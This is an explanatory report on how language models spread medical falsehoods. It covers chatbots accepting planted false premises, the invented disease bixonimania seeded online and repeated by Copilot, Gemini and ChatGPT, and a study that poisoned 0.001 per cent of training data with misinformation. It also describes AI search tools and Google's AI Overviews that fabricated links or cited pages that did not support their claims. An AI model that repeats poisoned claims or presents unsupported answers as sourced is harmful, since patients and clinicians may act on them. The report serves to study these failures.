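Newer models can do much better on invented names, at least under easier conditions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 made-up names of microbial species. The models had to group each species by how much they knew about it, and the prompt explicitly allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. Overall, 33.6 per cent of the answers claimed some knowledge of a species that does not exist. GPT-5 was right about 97.5 per cent of the names and Grok 4 about 96 per cent. The best model, GPT-5-nano, reached 99.5 per cent, while Llama 3.2-3B reached 8 per cent. GPT-5-nano and Llama 3.2-3B are both small models, so size alone does not explain the difference.

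These figures do not show that GPT-5 has solved the problem Omar's team found. The microbe test gave the model a name without context and an alternative to making up an answer, whereas the clinical cases placed the invented detail among plausible ones and initially gave no hint that anything might be wrong.

In a later study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues placed false information in hospital discharge notes, simulated cases and social media posts. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) says they inserted one fabricated recommendation into each real discharge note, such as advice to "drink cold milk" for a patient bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The University of Nebraska Medical Center puts the study's size at 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

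The models accepted mistakes in realistic discharge notes more often than in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Trusting a discharge note over a social media post is usually sensible, but it becomes dangerous when the note is wrong, and hospital software mostly handles such documents.

### Going along with a request

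*When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 study, found that models do not reliably resist illogical requests based on false premises, even when they have the knowledge to see the flaw. The study used 550 common drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. Anyone who knows the drugs would recognise a request that treats the two names as different drugs as absurd. For example, it makes no sense to advise patients to stop taking Tylenol and take acetaminophen instead, because they are the same drug.

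A test of medical knowledge would not detect this problem, because a model can correctly answer that Tylenol is acetaminophen and still write the misleading advice when someone asks for it. Post-training rewards helpful replies, and doing what the user asked generally looks more helpful than disputing the question.

Warnings also seem to help here. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports another experiment led by Mount Sinai, in which 20 models responded to prepared clinical instructions. Brief safety reminders lowered the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent, and 19 of the 20 models improved. The experiment did not plant invented terms or measure injuries to patients, but it supports the view that models can question a request to some extent and often don't unless prompted.

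However, a standing warning to expect errors in every case could also lead a model to treat a genuine but rare test as suspect. A fair trial of such a warning would include unusual true details alongside the invented ones and count the model's mistakes on both.

### Bixonimania

In the tests with planted details, the user supplies the falsehood. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to see whether a falsehood placed on the internet would reach users who had never heard of it. In early 2024, she and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. They published two blog posts about it, then two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review.

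The team filled the papers with clues that the disease was fake. Its name is wrong, since doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. This author worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included the Galactic Triad. At least one of the papers stated, "This entire paper is made up."

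In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of the questions that prompted these answers named the condition, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

The second kind of question provides much better evidence, because a model that brings up bixonimania when the user hasn't named it must have got the name from the planted texts. An answer to "What is bixonimania?" could be a guess based on the name, since Omar's experiments show that chatbots often explain an invented term that appears nowhere else. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis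 and allergies, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers use to train models. But the first blog post appeared in March 2024 and the first preprint in late April, which left very little time to train and release a new model before the earliest answers, so Copilot probably found the material by searching the web. To prevent the same false answer, a developer would have to filter the training data in the first case and the search results in the second.

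At least one group of human authors was also fooled. Their paper cited a bixonimania preprint and described the condition as an emerging form of discolouration around the eyes. It passed peer review at the journal *Cureus*, which retracted it in March 2026. Smithsonian magazine infers that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them, and the preprints' contents make that hard to dispute. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation in a peer-reviewed journal then made the chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real.

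The corrections came slowly and unevenly. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that ChatGPT called the condition "made-up" on 11 March 2026 but still occasionally described it as a "proposed subtype", and that Copilot called it "not widely recognized". Copilot's description is true in a sense, but it would leave a worried patient thinking the disease exists.

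The experiment is a demonstration and gives no error rate, because the team did not ask each chatbot a fixed set of questions and count the answers. The risk to patients was also small by design. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit any harm, and someone who wrongly believes they have bixonimania might only buy special glasses, whereas a planted paper about a cancer drug could do more serious harm.

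### A phrase that nobody meant to write

False material can enter the training data by accident. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to image very small objects, but some scientific papers refer to "vegetative electron microscopy", which does not exist. In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced the phrase to two probable origins.

One source of the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was an error in digitising two-column papers from the 1950s. The software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. The second source was probably a mistranslation. In Persian, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and the phrase appeared decades later in the English text of papers by Iranian researchers.

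Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them passages from the old papers to complete. GPT-3 regularly produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers considered Common Crawl the most likely source, but only the developers could confirm this, because they do not publish their full training data.

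The phrase does not endanger patients directly. It is mainly useful as a warning sign, since an author who writes it has probably copied, mistranslated or generated the text without checking it. It is also very hard to remove. A developer can delete a known phrase from the training data, but nobody knows how many similar scanning errors have gone unnoticed.

### How a learned falsehood differs from a guess

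When a model makes up the size of a trial it has never read about, the false number isn't in its training text. With bixonimania and vegetative electron microscopy, the falsehood is in the training text, so a model that repeats it is predicting that text accurately. Kalai and colleagues deliberately assume error-free training text in their mathematical account of pretraining, so their account does not cover these cases.

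Agreement between models can help to confirm a reference, but not a claim that they all took from the same false source. Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all treated bixonimania, an invented condition, as real, so a user who consulted all three would have felt reassured. Rewarding models for abstaining might not help much either, because the model already has an answer from the false source. It needs some way to judge whether the source is trustworthy.

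A small amount of false training text may be enough to increase a model's harmful replies. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001 per cent of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8 per cent, while the model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same. A separate check against a structured database of medical relationships caught about 92 per cent of the harmful content.

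The amount needed may be even smaller for a new term. A false claim that aspirin is an antibiotic would have to compete with a vast number of correct statements about aspirin. When bixonimania appeared, the fake blog posts and preprints were the entire literature on it.

### Summaries that say more than the study

A model can misstate a source even when the source is accurate and the model has been given the text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

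Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop the limits on who was studied, so that a result for certain patients becomes a statement about a treatment in general. It can change the past tense to the present, so that "did not result in" becomes "does not increase", or it can turn a finding into a recommendation. They counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it went further than the original, without assessing whether the broader claim was true.

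One abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. It also reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. The summary omits the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a general claim of safety.

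Twenty per cent of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows the share for the models' summaries, after a simple request and after a prompt telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
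| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries worse in every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might cause it, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test this. The warning in Omar's experiment that the user's information may be wrong gives the model something specific to look for, whereas a general request for accuracy does not tell it that broad conclusions are the problem.

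Peters and Chin-Yee report some of their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They write that ChatGPT-4o's summaries were about nine times as likely as the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but in the table the share of texts with one only roughly tripled, from 20 per cent of the original abstracts to 65 per cent of the summaries. Odds are the number of texts that have a feature divided by the number that don't. They are 65 to 35 for ChatGPT-4o and 20 to 80 for the abstracts, which gives an odds ratio of about 7.4. The same caution applies to the finding that models' summaries of full articles were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as summaries by experts writing for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

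The recommendation to use Claude also needs some care. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals in the statistical tests, but that does not make them equivalent. With the simple request, 40 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained a broad conclusion, twice the share in the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a product now.

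The study did not measure how much harm these summaries could do. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with", a common kind of shift, would rarely alter a prescription. Turning a finding into a recommendation is more worrying, but the four older models did this in only 1.5 to 3 per cent of summaries after the simple request. Dropping the limits on a result falls between these two in seriousness, and matters most to patients who are older or sicker than the people in the trial, or who take different drugs from them.

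### A manuscript written from notes

A model that writes a whole article has more room to overstate a point than one that writes a summary. Matsubara, Matsubara and Kotani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, imagined an inexperienced doctor who returns from a conference with a few notes and asks a chatbot to turn them into a paper. They gave ChatGPT-5 six bullet points on placenta percreta, a dangerous pregnancy condition in which the placenta grows through the wall of the womb, and asked for a short article with references.

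The article was readable, and all nine of its references were appropriate, but the researchers found three incorrect statements. One, which they considered dangerous, was that well-prepared second-tier hospitals could now achieve good results with this surgery. Shigeki Matsubara, a specialist in the condition, holds that only centres of excellence should perform it and that operations elsewhere could end in disaster.

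Matsubara and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of medically correct input, but the input was only partly correct. They deliberately included a false premise in the last bullet point, which stated that such hospitals "may now manage such cases". Their prompt also specified the conclusion that the surgery had become safer. ChatGPT accepted a false premise hidden among true ones, as the chatbots did with serum neurostatin, rather than distorting a correct source. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers call this problem "premise amplification".

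When asked to check the finished article, ChatGPT noted that the text referred only to well-prepared hospitals with several specialties, and judged this "consistent with current thinking". An author who wanted to be finished would have read this as approval, though a more cautious one might have taken the hint and looked further.

Their other experiment, on high cholesterol, is closer to an error by the model itself. ChatGPT's article concluded that the condition calls for "patience rather than urgency" and did not mention familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form that affects about one person in 300 to 500 and needs early, intensive treatment. The advice is reasonable for many patients but could be fatal for some. Two articles are too few to calculate an error rate, but they show how a text can mislead by omission even if a reader who checks each sentence finds little to correct.

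### Errors in clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, programs that turn a conversation with a patient into a draft medical note. One would expect few errors, since the source is complete and the task is narrow. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues tested 18 versions of such a system in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). Each version wrote notes for 25 staged primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes and 12,999 sentences.

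The researchers recruited 50 doctors and assigned two to each sentence to check it against the transcript. A sentence counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. The doctors also looked for omissions, meaning clinically relevant statements in the transcript that were missing from the note. They labelled an error "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

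The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences, or 1.47 per cent, and 84 of these were major. Of the hallucinations, 43 per cent were fabrications and 30 per cent were negations, which reverse a fact. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note with instructions for the next clinician. Omissions were more frequent than hallucinations. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712, or 3.45 per cent, were left out of the notes, and 286 of these omissions were major.

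The 1.47 per cent rate is per sentence, but doctors sign whole notes. The notes averaged about one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. Some notes probably contained several errors, so the share of notes affected would be lower than these figures suggest. At these average rates, a doctor who sees 25 patients in a day would have to find around 20 major errors.

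The averages also combine good and bad versions of the system. In one version, the model broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. That version's 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, 30 per cent of the total for all 18 versions. One of the best versions had one major hallucination and 10 major omissions.

That version replaced an earlier one whose prompt told the model that every decision was "life or death" and must be completely accurate. The new prompt replaced this sentence with detailed instructions, such as to record important negative findings and mark missing information as unknown. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, and major omissions from 24 to 10. Several things changed at once and the samples were small, but the result fits the finding by Peters and Chin-Yee that urging a model to be accurate helps less than one might hope.

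Real consultations may be harder, because the study began with written transcripts of staged conversations and did not test whether software could follow two people talking over each other. The researchers also had a commercial interest, since the 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues lists all six authors as working at Tortus AI, a London company that makes software for clinical notes.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from 2024, compared model-written notes with the notes emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to another team. Reviewers rated the model's notes somewhat lower. They gave the top mark for correctness in 65 per cent of their ratings of the model's notes and 91 per cent of their ratings of the doctors' notes. On patient safety, the model's notes averaged 4.06 out of 5 and the doctors' notes averaged 4.50.

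Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 paper that proposes reporting standards. Part of the variation comes from how researchers count. If the 191 hallucinations found by Asgari and colleagues had each fallen in a different note, the same data could be reported as a rate of 42 per cent of notes. Definitions also differ. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues count any misleading medical content as hallucination. For a scribe, however, even a true statement about a disease is an error if nobody made it during the consultation.

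### Medical answers rated by clinicians

In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (March 2026), Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman used Llama-70B-Instruct to write questions and answers from passages in medical textbooks. Medically trained reviewers checked 5,543 of these pairs against the passages and classed 1,090 (19.7 per cent) as hallucinated, even though the model had been given the relevant text.

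The definition was deliberately broad, covering false and fabricated statements as well as answers that were irrelevant or did not follow the instructions. Colelough and colleagues argue that in medicine it is better to count too many errors than to miss a harmful one. This is reasonable for a safety test, but it means the rate includes more than confident falsehoods.

They also report that 98.8 per cent of the pairs received the highest rating for plausibility, and conclude that the output almost always seems plausible to a non-expert. The rating does not quite support this, because no non-experts took part and reviewers scored how relevant each pair was to general practice. A false answer about diabetes is highly relevant to general practice whether or not it would convince anyone.

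In another experiment, clinicians ranked answers from eight models and labelled each one good, okay or bad. The hallucination rate was 27.1 per cent for a model with one billion parameters and 9.3 per cent for one with 70 billion. The share of bad answers was 15.4 per cent for the smaller model and 4.1 per cent for the larger. None of the six models named in the paper is as small as one billion parameters, so it is unclear which system the higher figures describe. The clinicians agreed only weakly on the rankings, but more on the labels.

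The wording of a question affected even the larger models. Changes such as asking which tuberculosis drug is not safe for a patient with HIV, instead of which one is safe, raised hallucinations by 6 to 9 per cent. Models also had trouble with lists. Clinicians examined answers that were supposed to list every reason not to prescribe metformin, a common diabetes drug, and found that six of the eight models had left out real reasons or added unsupported ones.

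A "bad" answer may be harmless, and few studies measure harm. Only one of the 30 studies of medical summaries in a review cited by *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* analysed the risk to patients. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, argue that a simple error rate can mislead because it counts a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol as one hallucination each, although a clinician who acts on them will do very different things. They therefore sorted errors by their possible consequences when they tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which were about things that do not exist.

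The NOHARM study comes closest to estimating the harm from models' medical advice. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, describe how researchers compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with a standard set by 29 doctors. The share of responses that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 24.5 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures include advice that was dangerous because it was incomplete, so they are not rates of false claims. They also measure potential harm, not actual harm. A doctor might well notice the problem before anyone followed the advice, but a patient asking alone at home would be less likely to.

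## What a search engine does when it finds nothing, and what a model does instead

A patient who looks up a symptom on a search engine can also find bad advice, but a search engine shows documents that already exist, so it can return an empty page when none match. A language model composes its answer token by token, so it can always produce more text.

### How a search can return nothing

A search engine builds its index before anyone types a query. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists each word with the places where the word occurs. A tiny medical collection might have these entries:

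- dexamethasone: documents 2, 5 and 9
- croup: documents 5, 9 and 14
- adults: documents 2 and 14

To find documents that contain several words, the engine takes the overlap between the lists of documents for each word. "Dexamethasone" and "croup" share documents 5 and 9. Neither is on the list for "adults", so adding that word leaves an empty set, which is a normal result, and the engine reports that nothing matches. A model, by contrast, always has a token to pick because it chooses from a softmax distribution, which is never empty.

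Some newer engines compare meanings instead of words. They convert the query and every document into lists of numbers and pick the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Some document is always closest, so such an engine can return nothing only if its developers have set a minimum similarity.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up millions of references by title and had to limit how much a matching title could differ. For each title, their system fetched the 20 most similar records from two large databases, whether or not the right paper was among them. One rule accepted a record if turning one title into the other took deletions and insertions of no more than a tenth of the titles' combined length. Changing "Dexamethasone for recurrent croup in adults" to "Dexamethasone for recurrent croup in children" takes 12 deletions and insertions,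 and the titles have 88 characters in total. The ratio is 0.14, so the rule rejects the match, but a limit of 0.15 would have accepted the wrong paper.

### One made-up title in three systems

Suppose a researcher wants to read "Dexamethasone for recurrent croup in adults: the CRADOX trial", a title invented for this example. The title is plausible because dexamethasone is a real treatment for croup, an infection of the upper airway that causes a barking cough, mostly in small children.

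PubMed has no record with this title. Depending on how the researcher enters it, PubMed either reports no results or reports that it cannot find the phrase and lists records that contain some of the words. Google can likewise report no exact match for the title in quotation marks, then list pages for the same words without the quotation marks. Most of these partial matches would probably be about children. A hurried reader might mistake one for the trial, but anyone who opens the page can see that it describes a different study.

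A model without search receives only the title, which supplies a drug, a disease, a group of patients and a name. That is enough to write a summary, and the model may add a dose, a number of patients and a result. It may also reply that it does not know the trial, as the better models did with most of the made-up microbes. PubMed gives its notice after comparing the title with its records. The model's reply can look just like that notice, but it depends on how familiar the title is and how the developers trained the model to respond, so the model might reply the same way about a real but obscure trial.

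### What an empty result can mean

A search that finds nothing does not prove that a paper is fake. The index may not cover it, or the query may be badly worded. A Southern Connecticut State University library guide advises students who cannot find a known article in Google Scholar to put the title in quotation marks or add an author's surname. It also warns that an article without a "Cited by" link may still have citations that Google Scholar has not recorded.

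The work by Zhao and colleagues gives an idea of how often a search fails to find real sources. Their first search found no match for 4.9 per cent of references. Many of these were to news articles, reports and other documents that scholarly databases do not cover, and leaving them out reduced the share to 2.33 per cent. Software had misread the titles of others, and extracting those titles again reduced it to 1.54 per cent. Some of the remaining references were to papers in non-English journals, whose titles had been translated or left in the original language. A small share of references also went unmatched before ChatGPT existed.

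A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that a paper was invented when the index covers more of the relevant literature. Suppose that 5 out of 100 references are invented. An index that can find 98 per cent of the real ones misses about 2 of the 95, so about 5 of the 7 searches that find nothing are for invented papers. An index that can find only 80 per cent misses 19 real papers, so only 5 of the 24 searches that find nothing are for invented ones. Finding nothing in PubMed is therefore good evidence that a supposed drug trial in a leading English-language journal does not exist, but much weaker evidence when the reference is to a conference abstract or a paper in a small regional journal.

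### When only poor pages match

A search can also fail when it returns results. In 2018, the technology researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids, search terms for which few or no reliable documents exist. A search engine can only rank the documents it has, so if every match is poor, a poor page comes first. A void can form when a new term appears before experts have written about it, and someone who wants to spread a false claim can fill it on purpose.

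There was no real research on bixonimania, so even a search engine that worked perfectly would have returned the planted preprints. But a person who opened one could have seen the clues that it was fake, which the chatbots' answers left out.

### Search engines and models on 150 health questions

In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) compared the two on 150 yes-or-no questions, such as whether evening primrose oil can help treat eczema. They put each question to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected the top 20 results. They then used GPT-3 to classify passages from each page as answering yes, no or neither. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered the same questions without search. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

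The search engines gave the right answer 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and the models about 80 per cent. However, most of the engines' failures were pages that gave no clear answer. When the researchers set these aside, 80 to 90 per cent of the remaining pages were right. About 10 to 15 per cent of all results gave a wrong answer.

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues simulated a search engine user who skips pages without an answer and accepts the first clear yes or no. This user needed two pages or fewer on average, but still did worse than good models. One possible reason is that the figure of 80 to 90 per cent counts pages, and easy questions may have more pages that answer them. A more careful simulated user, who read on until three pages had given an answer and followed the majority, had to look at about five pages and made decisions no better than the first user's.

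The yes-or-no format also helped the models, because a model that guessed blindly would get half of the questions right, whereas a web page that doesn't address the question scores nothing. The models' results varied with the wording of the prompt and the set of questions. Even with the prompt that worked best overall, GPT-4 got only 68 per cent right on one of the three sets.

There were a few questions that no model answered correctly. On these, the share of the search engines' top ten results with the right answer fell from 50–60 per cent to 4–23 per cent. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues conclude that search engines also return incorrect information for difficult questions. But the measure counts a page with no answer as a failure, so it doesn't show how many pages were wrong and how many were merely unhelpful, a difference that matters to someone about to take a drug.

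### When a wrong answer costs more than none

Whether the search engine or the model is better depends on how much harm an error does. The following figures are illustrative and only loosely resemble the study's results. A search engine gives the right answer 65 per cent of the time, no answer 25 per cent and a wrong answer 10 per cent. A model always answers and is right 80 per cent of the time. As in the earlier calculation of when a guess pays, a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and an error costs L points. The average scores are

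engine = 0.65 − 0.10L

model = 0.80 − 0.20L

Compared with the search engine, the model gains 0.15 points from its extra right answers and loses 0.10L points from its extra errors, where L is the penalty for each error. The two scores are equal when L is 1.5, and the search engine scores higher when L is above that.

| Cost of an error | Search engine | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
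| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 9 | −0.25 | −1.00 |

The model is the better choice for a quiz question, but the search engine is better for a drug dose, where an error could easily do three times as much harm as a right answer does good. At a penalty of 9, both scores are negative, and a person would do better to ask a pharmacist than to act on either result.

The calculation assumes that finding no answer does no harm, which is not true in an emergency. If a missing answer loses c points, the penalty for an error has to exceed 1.5 + 2.5c before the engine is better. With c at 0.4, the threshold rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The calculation also assumes that the model always answers. A model that was right 85 per cent of the time, abstained 10 per cent and was wrong 5 per cent would beat this search engine at any penalty.

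### When retrieval misses the answer

Many current systems combine the two technologies through retrieval. A search component fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. The user no longer sees the search results first, so they learn that the results were empty or useless only if the model's answer includes that information.

If a user asked about the made-up CRADOX trial, the search component would probably fetch passages about dexamethasone for children with croup. A good answer would be that the system found no such trial. But the passages add real doses and patient numbers to the prompt, and the model may attach them to the trial the user named. The answer could then include accurate figures and a working link but describe a trial that nobody ran.

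*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of this problem, calls a set of documents sufficient if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The documents do not have to be true, so a bixonimania preprint would be sufficient to answer the question of what causes bixonimania.

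In a small test with labels from human raters, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the documents were sufficient 93 per cent of the time. The researchers then used it to sort questions from three general-knowledge sets. In one set, more than half of the questions came with insufficient documents. The table shows how often three models abstained with and without documents.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
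|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this decline is welcome, because the documents often contained the answer and accuracy improved overall. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, though Claude abstained more than the others. Joren and colleagues suggest that any material in the prompt may make a model more confident, even if it does not answer the question.

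A developer could make the system abstain whenever the documents are insufficient, but this would also discard many right answers. The leading models correctly answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions that had insufficient documents, sometimes because they already knew the answer and sometimes because the documents filled one gap in their knowledge. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence and withholding the answers that seemed most likely to be wrong. Among the answers the system still gave, the share that were right rose by 2 to 10 per cent. Training models on examples of "I don't know" worked less well, since they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. The models date from 2024 and the questions were not medical, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current clinical system would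 perform.

Even documents sufficient to answer a question help only if they are correct. When Fernández-Pichel and colleagues gave models three passages from Google's results, the models rarely failed if all three were correct, but accuracy fell sharply on two of the three sets of questions if all three were wrong. On one set, good passages raised an old GPT-3 model's accuracy from 36 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

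Systems built for scholarly literature can at least rule out invented references. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design in which each retrieved passage has a unique code, and the model cites the passage by writing only that code. An ordinary program then checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the full reference from the database. A code with no match exposes the error, much as an empty search page would.

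### AI search tools that would not come back empty

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, making 1,600 queries in total. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

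Together, the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37 per cent for Perplexity to 94 per cent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

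Some publishers had blocked the crawlers that collect web pages for the tools, so a tool might have had no way to find their articles. CJR expected a tool in that position to decline to answer or express doubt. Many tools instead named a different article or made up a link. Of the 200 citations from Grok 3, 154 led to error pages.

The researchers picked only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. The test therefore shows that the tools failed at a task ordinary search could do, but not how the two compare on excerpts in general. Each query ran only once, and the subject was news. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the error rates are out of date, but the results remain a clear example of search tools that did not report their failure to find something.

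### Health answers in Google's AI Overviews

Google now places AI Overviews above its ordinary results for many searches. These are short answers that its Gemini model writes, usually with links to web pages. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote the marking criteria for each question.

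Google showed an overview for 96.4 per cent of the questions, and about 9 per cent of those overviews cited no source. This share was 17.6 per cent for questions the researchers classed as high-risk and 6.4 per cent for those classed as low-risk. An overview without sources could mean that Google found no suitable page and Gemini answered anyway, but the study could not observe the inside of Google's system.

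When an overview did cite pages, they often didn't support what it said. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. A program that compares statements with sources found support for 47.1 per cent of the cited statements it could check. The program was stricter than human checkers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 45 to 69 per cent. A fifth of all statements were factual claims without a citation.

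A statement without support can still be true, so Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2 per cent of the points for accuracy and lost most of the rest through omissions rather than false statements. But for 2,065 questions, the doctors had listed inaccurate or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2 per cent of the overviews for those questions made at least one. The overviews did better on emergencies, where 94.9 per cent told the user to seek care with suitable urgency.

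Overviews whose statements had better support were no more accurate, and those without sources scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write an answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Testing this would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without search. If either explanation is right, the link beside a claim does not show where the claim came from.

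The study's questions averaged 44 words, far more than most people type into Google, and among the shorter ones only 5.8 per cent of overviews lacked sources. An earlier audit of non-medical searches, which Agnoli and colleagues discuss, found only 11 per cent of claims unsupported, though it used simpler questions and a different program to judge them. The researchers also did not grade Google's ordinary results against the doctors' criteria. The overviews cited fewer than half of the top five results and relied more on commercial health sites, but the study does not show that a person who read those five pages would have been better informed.

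In January 2026, months before this audit, Google defended its overviews after a *Guardian* investigation. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* recounts that one overview listed normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, and another told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called that advice "completely incorrect" and potentially dangerous.

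According to Search Engine Journal, Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. Google also said that the vast majority of overviews were factual and helpful, and about as accurate as its other search features, including featured snippets, which are extracts copied from a web page. That comparison may be fair but not reassuring, because in 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*) found medical safeguards in only 11 per cent of the overviews and 7 per cent of the snippets.

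Google also removed the overviews for some searches about liver tests, leaving users with the ordinary results. But IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of those searches could still produce an overview. Blocking particular queries is a weak remedy because people can ask the same question in many ways.

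### Invented papers in Google Scholar

A search that finds nothing can expose an invented paper only if the index has no record of it, and Google Scholar can create such a record. Tay, a librarian, explains that a citation index collects papers, extracts their reference lists and tries to match each reference to a document it already holds. When Google Scholar cannot find a match, it may create a record from the reference, labelled "CITATION" and usually without a link to a text. These records are useful for real books and old printed articles that have no online copy. But an invented paper can also get a record, which then collects citations like any other.

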